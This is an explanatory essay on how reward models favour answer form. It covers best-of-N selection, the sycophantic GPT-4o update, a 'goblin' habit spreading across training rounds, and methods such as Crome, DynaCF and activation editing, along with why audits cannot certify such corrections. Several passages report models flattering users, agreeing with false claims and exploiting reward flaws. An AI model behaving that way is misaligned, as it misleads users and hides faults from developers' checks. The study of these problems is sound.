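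Real training only approximates this optimum and often stops well short of it. The formula also shows that a bonus is harmless if the starting policy never produces the form it rewards, because that form's probability is zero and multiplying it by any weight leaves it at zero.

Even the slight preference that Juzek and Ward measured could matter. A 52.4 per cent win rate corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.1 points, which at β = 0.1 would raise the share of a style from 10 to about 22 per cent. In their comparison of Llama models, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. But the raters' taste doesn't explain that word, since when the abstract with more of the listed words contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6 per cent of the time. They may have grown wary of the word by then, or another part of the model's training may have encouraged it.

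### Best-of-N selection

Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers can have a comparable effect without any training. If the answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny bonus for bold type means the system returns a bold answer whenever at least one of the N has bold type. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of having bold type, the probability of this is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 47 per cent for six answers, 65 per cent for ten and 96 per cent for thirty.

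Other differences between the answers weaken the effect. If those differences make the scores normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, a 0.2-point bonus for bold type raises its share among selected answers to only about 13 per cent when the highest-scoring of ten answers is selected. Selection therefore favours form most when the answers are close in quality or the evaluator cannot tell which is better.

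Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's preferences predict the effect of selection. In each prompt, the user asked a question with a known answer and suggested a wrong answer. A language model wrote 64 responses per prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. In a separate best-of-N test, agreement became more common on such prompts as N increased, and less common on the others. Agreeing with a false claim is a fault of content, but the same comparison of average scores applies to form.

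### Two cases from OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

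OpenAI's usual tests had not revealed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

OpenAI's sycophantic update is good evidence that users' immediate approval was a poor measure of what the company wanted, because its model guidelines discourage sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about the reward, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update also included memory changes and newer data. The company did not report how the reward scored flattering and plain versions of the same answer, or what happened when it trained the model without the thumbs ratings. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the cause was closest to rater taste,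 with users as the raters. But the behaviour went beyond form, since encouraging an impulsive decision is part of what a response does.

OpenAI traced a surge in mentions of goblins to its "Nerdy" reward. This is a clearer case of a verbal habit, and the evidence about the reward is more direct because OpenAI compared scores for outputs on the same task. Its audit shows how widespread the preference was across datasets, but not how much mentioning a goblin raised the score. OpenAI also did not explain why the reward favoured creatures, so we cannot tell whether the cause was rater taste, confounded data or poor generalisation.

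Part of the problem was that the policy's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins spread to conversations the reward never scored. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, where playful language was welcome. But during training, these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt. An auditor who tested the reward only on Nerdy prompts might have found its preference for these words and reasonably considered it harmless.

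The habit could also grow from one round of training to the next. OpenAI found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which models learn from earlier models' rewarded outputs. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. In the bold-type example, a second round of training with the same bonus would start at 45 per cent instead of 10 and end at 86.

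## Removing a form bias and checking that it is gone

Developers can correct a form bias before training by changing the preference pairs, during training by giving some pairs less weight, or after training by editing the reward model's activations. Each approach has reduced a bias on fixed test sets. It is harder to show that a policy trained on the corrected reward gives better answers, because the policy may start exploiting another flaw in the reward.

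### Training on rewritten pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes Crome, a method that adds rewritten answers to the training data. For each prompt, a language model lists the qualities that should determine the reward, such as accuracy and relevance. A language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time, and the reward model trains on pairs of better and worse versions.

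For the jacket question, the rewriter could take a polished answer that gives £100 and change only the arithmetic, so that it gives £96. Both versions have the same layout, so the reward model cannot lower its loss on this pair by rewarding polish.

Crome also puts pairs of answers under an unrelated question, such as who wrote *Middlemarch*, and labels them as ties. The target probability for a tie is 50 per cent. If d is the difference between the two scores, the usual loss becomes:

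−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. Suppose a reward model adds two points for polish regardless of the question. When a polished and a plain answer are both placed under the *Middlemarch* question, its loss is 1.13, which it can reduce by dropping the bonus. Crome's main advantage over methods that target a named bias is that nobody has to identify polish as a possible bias beforehand.

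However, the rewrites can change more than the attribute they target. In one printed example, the version with improved accuracy also explains how greenhouse gases trap heat and why darker land absorbs more radiation. This makes it longer than the original, so the pair could encourage a preference for length. Putting the same two versions under an unrelated question should discourage that preference, but a reward model could fit both pairs by rewarding length only when an answer is on topic. The list of quality attributes also comes from the language model, and for the greenhouse gas question it included conciseness, which is partly a matter of form.

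Crome raised average accuracy by up to 5.3 per cent on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a policy trained with Crome had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 52.4 per cent for one trained with the uncorrected reward model. In best-of-N selection, Crome chose refusals to harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often.

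### Giving less weight to fragile pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original pairs but change how much each one counts. They use fixed rules to neutralise the form of the chosen response, and check whether the reward model still prefers it to the rejected one. If m is the chosen response's lead before the change and m′ is its lead afterwards, the pair's sensitivity s and weight w are:

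s = |m − m′| + μ × (1 if m′ < 0, otherwise 0)

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

The constant μ is an extra penalty for pairs whose preference flips. If there are several altered versions, the method averages over them. Suppose μ is 0.3 and a polished answer leads by 0.3 points but trails by 0.1 without the polish. The sensitivity is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the pair keeps 30 per cent of its weight. A pair whose lead falls from 1.5 to 1.4 has a sensitivity of 0.1 and keeps 90 per cent.

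Liu and colleagues trained reward models from two sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer in hard comparisons has the more elaborate style. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent on hard comparisons and stayed at about 91 per cent on easy ones. By the formulas used earlier for RM-Bench, the share of its choices that followed correctness rose from 66 to 71 per cent, while the share that followed style fell from 75 to 71 per cent. The model therefore became both better at recognising correct answers and less sensitive to style. The larger model's accuracy on hard comparisons improved less, from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent.

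The weights need to be recalculated as the reward model trains. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, accuracy on hard comparisons fell to 38.5 per cent, lower than with no reweighting. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts, so its sensitivities identify the wrong pairs.

Another weakness of the formula is that it uses the size of the change in the lead but ignores the direction. If a reward model wrongly penalises tables, removing a table from the chosen response increases its lead, and the formula gives the pair less weight even though the pair could have helped to correct the penalty. The method also never alters the rejected response, and Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on the resulting rewards.

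### Removing a direction from the activations

Developers can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues look for a direction that corresponds to the bias in h, the list of numbers from which the reward model calculates its score. For length, they average h over long correct solutions and over short correct solutions to the same questions, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p. They then remove the part of h that lies along it:

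h_new = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far h extends along p, and α is the strength of the correction, normally 1.

Suppose h has only two numbers, the first tracking length and the second correctness. The reward model's score is the second number minus half the first.

| Answer | h | Score | h after removal | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | (1, 2) | 1.5 | (0, 2) | 2 |
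| Long and correct | (4, 2) | 0 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Short and wrong | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The long and short correct answers differ by (3, 0), so p is (1, 0). The short wrong answer scores higher than the long correct one before the correction, but lower than both correct answers afterwards. The same correction would work if the reward model had favoured longer answers, because it removes the length signal whether that signal raises or lowers the reward.

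On school maths, the correction narrowed the gap between long and short correct solutions without reducing accuracy on the short ones. It also carried over to other prompts. For DeBERTa, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Removing a direction for hedging made all five reward models more likely to accept hedged answers. They then tended to prefer direct answers on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. Correcting for an answer's position in a list helped three of the five.

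These corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent at worst. The statistical test was lenient, though, because it was designed to rule out only a loss of five points or more.

The method fails when useful information lies along the same direction as the bias. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones. They also class sensitivity to particular models' styles as resistant to removal, because it is entangled with content. Even stated confidence was difficult to correct for. Removing its directions at full strength raised the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the confidence label it preferred from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Half strength left the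 second model's correlation unchanged.

### When a correction goes too far

The school maths test produced real cases like the short wrong answer in the two-number example. The four newer reward models preferred a short wrong solution more often when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection because it followed efforts to remove a preference for verbosity.

Overcorrection can also affect policies. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bu and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the training data. The resulting policy wrote 125 tokens on average, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. An AI judge preferred its answers in 25 per cent of comparisons and the alternative in 45 per cent.

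To find out what went wrong in such cases, a developer can apply the correction at partial strength. If half the correction gives a better policy than none, the full correction was too strong. If the correction doesn't help at any strength, it has probably removed something informative, such as the detail that made some long answers better.

A correction can also create a new bias. Suppose a reward model ignores length. Two answers to an easy question have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while two answers to a harder question have 300 and 400 words and both score 3. Across all four answers, the best-fitting line of score against length rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation with length, but the longer answer to each question now scores 0.8 points less than the shorter one. Training and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same question,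 so they will favour short answers.

Lamparth and colleagues found signs of this problem in a method by Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve to score against length and subtracts it from the score. They applied the method to five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 responses to a prompt. The average size of the overall correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the within-prompt correlation changed from +0.065 to −0.138, and the answers selected after the correction won 48.2 per cent of comparisons with those selected before. Two of the other reward models made slightly better selections after the correction.

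Removing the length direction worked better in the same test, improving selection for four of the five reward models. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose corrected selections won 46.2 per cent of comparisons, even though the correction had narrowed its length gap on school maths.

### Why an audit cannot certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues argue that better audits of this kind would not be enough. Their argument starts from how a correction works. Let φ₁ be length and g₁ the amount by which the score rises with length in the audit distribution, after allowing for the other listed features. The corrected reward is:

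r′ = r − g₁φ₁

The argument then runs as follows:

1. In the audit distribution, r′ has no remaining dependence on length, and its dependence on the other features is the same as before. An audit for length will pass by construction.
2. Training does not use the audit distribution. It makes high-scoring responses more likely among those that the starting policy writes.
3. Removing the reward for length therefore also changes whatever goes with length in the starting policy's responses. If its longer responses are more accurate, accuracy may fall. If its shorter responses sound more confident, confidence may rise.
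4. The audit distribution does not determine which features go together in those responses. The same correction can have identical audit scores and still help one policy and harm another.

Knowing the true reward of every audit response would not help, because those values would also be the same for both policies.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes of a correction by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether the true reward changed and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

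| True reward | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Bias substitution, neutral |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Bias substitution, harmful |

"Overcorrection" here applies only when the policy gets worse and the other spurious features don't change, which is narrower than its ordinary use. The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution. A length correction estimated from human labels may work when one estimated from an AI judge's labels fails.

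### An example with confidence and length

The proof uses two spurious features, length and confidence, and one real feature, accuracy. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy. The original reward is the sum of all three, the corrected reward is the sum of confidence and accuracy, and the true reward is accuracy alone. If the features are normally distributed and β = 1, training raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward.

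The table shows four starting policies. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated in all four, and the audit distribution is the same for each. Each arrow points from the result of training on the original reward to the result with the corrected reward.

| Policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Confidence | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
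| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Successful mitigation |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Harmful substitution |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

For policy 3, longer responses are slightly more accurate and less confident. The original reward encouraged longer responses, and this raised accuracy by 0.25 and lowered confidence by 0.5. The correction removes both effects.

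The original reward would have produced different results across the four policies, but all four end with the same confidence and accuracy after the correction. A developer who trains only on the corrected reward therefore cannot tell which result the original reward would have produced.

In the published proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, not negatively as in the table, so confidence falls after the correction. Under the taxonomy, this still counts as substitution. That seems too strict, because a reward that overvalued confidence would do less damage after the correction.

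The theorem applies only when the audit distribution differs from the starting policy's responses. An auditor who samples responses from that policy and knows β can estimate the result of training by reweighting them by exp(r/β), although the estimate is poor when training favours responses that the policy rarely produces. Audit scores can also have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. An audit can help a developer choose which corrections to try, but it cannot guarantee that a correction has worked.

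### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for bias substitution in real training. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored its responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to each prompt, and subtracted a penalty for length:

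reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each, for a total of twelve runs of 600 steps. After these runs, the policies answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and free-form trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the policy also stated how likely its answer was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
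|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Free-form accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but at λ = 8, free-form accuracy was 15 points lower than without it and stated confidence was four points higher. Training without a penalty had left both almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the difference. The policy's tendency to abandon its answer when a user objected did not change significantly. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were at or near the limit of what four seeds could detect.

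Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. They suggest that a length penalty removes hedges, which this reward model already scored poorly in the tests by Fein and colleagues.

The fall in accuracy is better established than this explanation. The researchers did not measure whether the reward model rewarded confidence in the trained policies' responses, and stated confidence rose far less than accuracy fell. A strong penalty might have damaged free-form answers in some other way, with the small rise in confidence as a side effect. Training again with a reward that also ignores confidence would help separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered at the same response length, confidence was probably part of the cause. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The four runs at λ = 8 varied widely, with a 95 per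 cent interval for accuracy from 29 to 52 per cent.

A developer who had checked only response length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success.

### What published corrections have shown

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported the evidence needed to certify a successful mitigation.

For five papers, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of them comes from new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. One of those two is by Fein and colleagues, and its two lead authors also worked on the survey. Another twelve papers, including the one on Crome, reported that policies improved but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on a policy's true reward.

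The survey applies a standard that most of the papers could not have known about. Some of the 30 corrections may well have worked, but a reader cannot yet tell which ones. Correcting several features together does not solve this problem if the researchers still check the result only on the audit distribution.

### Testing on the policy's own responses

To check the correction, the tester optimises one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compares their responses on correctness and on several features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the true reward and the full set of spurious features are enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes.

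They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two starting policies from different families. They also recommend reporting how widely the reward model's scores vary before and after the correction. If the correction shrinks every score, a policy may use less bold type only because the whole reward is weaker.

Best-of-N selection is the version of the test that takes the least compute. In their AlpacaEval experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used a small model's responses to 512 test prompts, with 64 responses per prompt, or about 33,000 in total. Researchers can reuse the same responses to test every reward model and correction. But selection can't show what a policy would learn to write after many training steps.

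Reinforcement learning is a better test but costs more. Testing two starting policies with two rewards and four seeds takes 16 runs. This is affordable for a model with three billion parameters, and Lamparth and colleagues ran their experiments on single rented GPUs, but it would be very expensive for a developer's largest model. Testing on a small model is cheaper, but their theorem shows that the same correction can affect different starting policies differently. A small-scale test is therefore more reliable for detecting a bad correction than for confirming a good one.

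The true reward is also hard to measure without an answer key. For open-ended tasks, developers would need human experts or an AI judge that they had tested separately for the features in question.

### Features that nobody listed

The most serious objection is that a tester can track only the features on the list. Lamparth and colleagues accept this and say that a good result should be reported as "no substitution within the measured panel".

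Measuring correctness gives some protection against unlisted habits. If a policy adopts one that makes its answers less accurate, the test will misclassify the substitution as overcorrection, but the developer will still know not to use the correction. A habit that leaves accuracy unchanged is harder to catch. For example, a policy that learned to put triple spaces between words could pass the test, although its answers would be harder to read.

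The automated search by Wang and colleagues, which found the reward for triple spaces, could suggest features to add to the list. Any bias it finds would have to be measured again in the optimised policies, because a policy does not always learn the reward model's bias.

Authorship methods offer another check that needs no list. A tester could train a classifier to tell apart the two policies' responses to the same prompts, using responses of similar length. If the classifier did much better than guessing on new prompts, something other than length must have changed. People could then read the responses it classified most confidently and decide whether the change was harmful.
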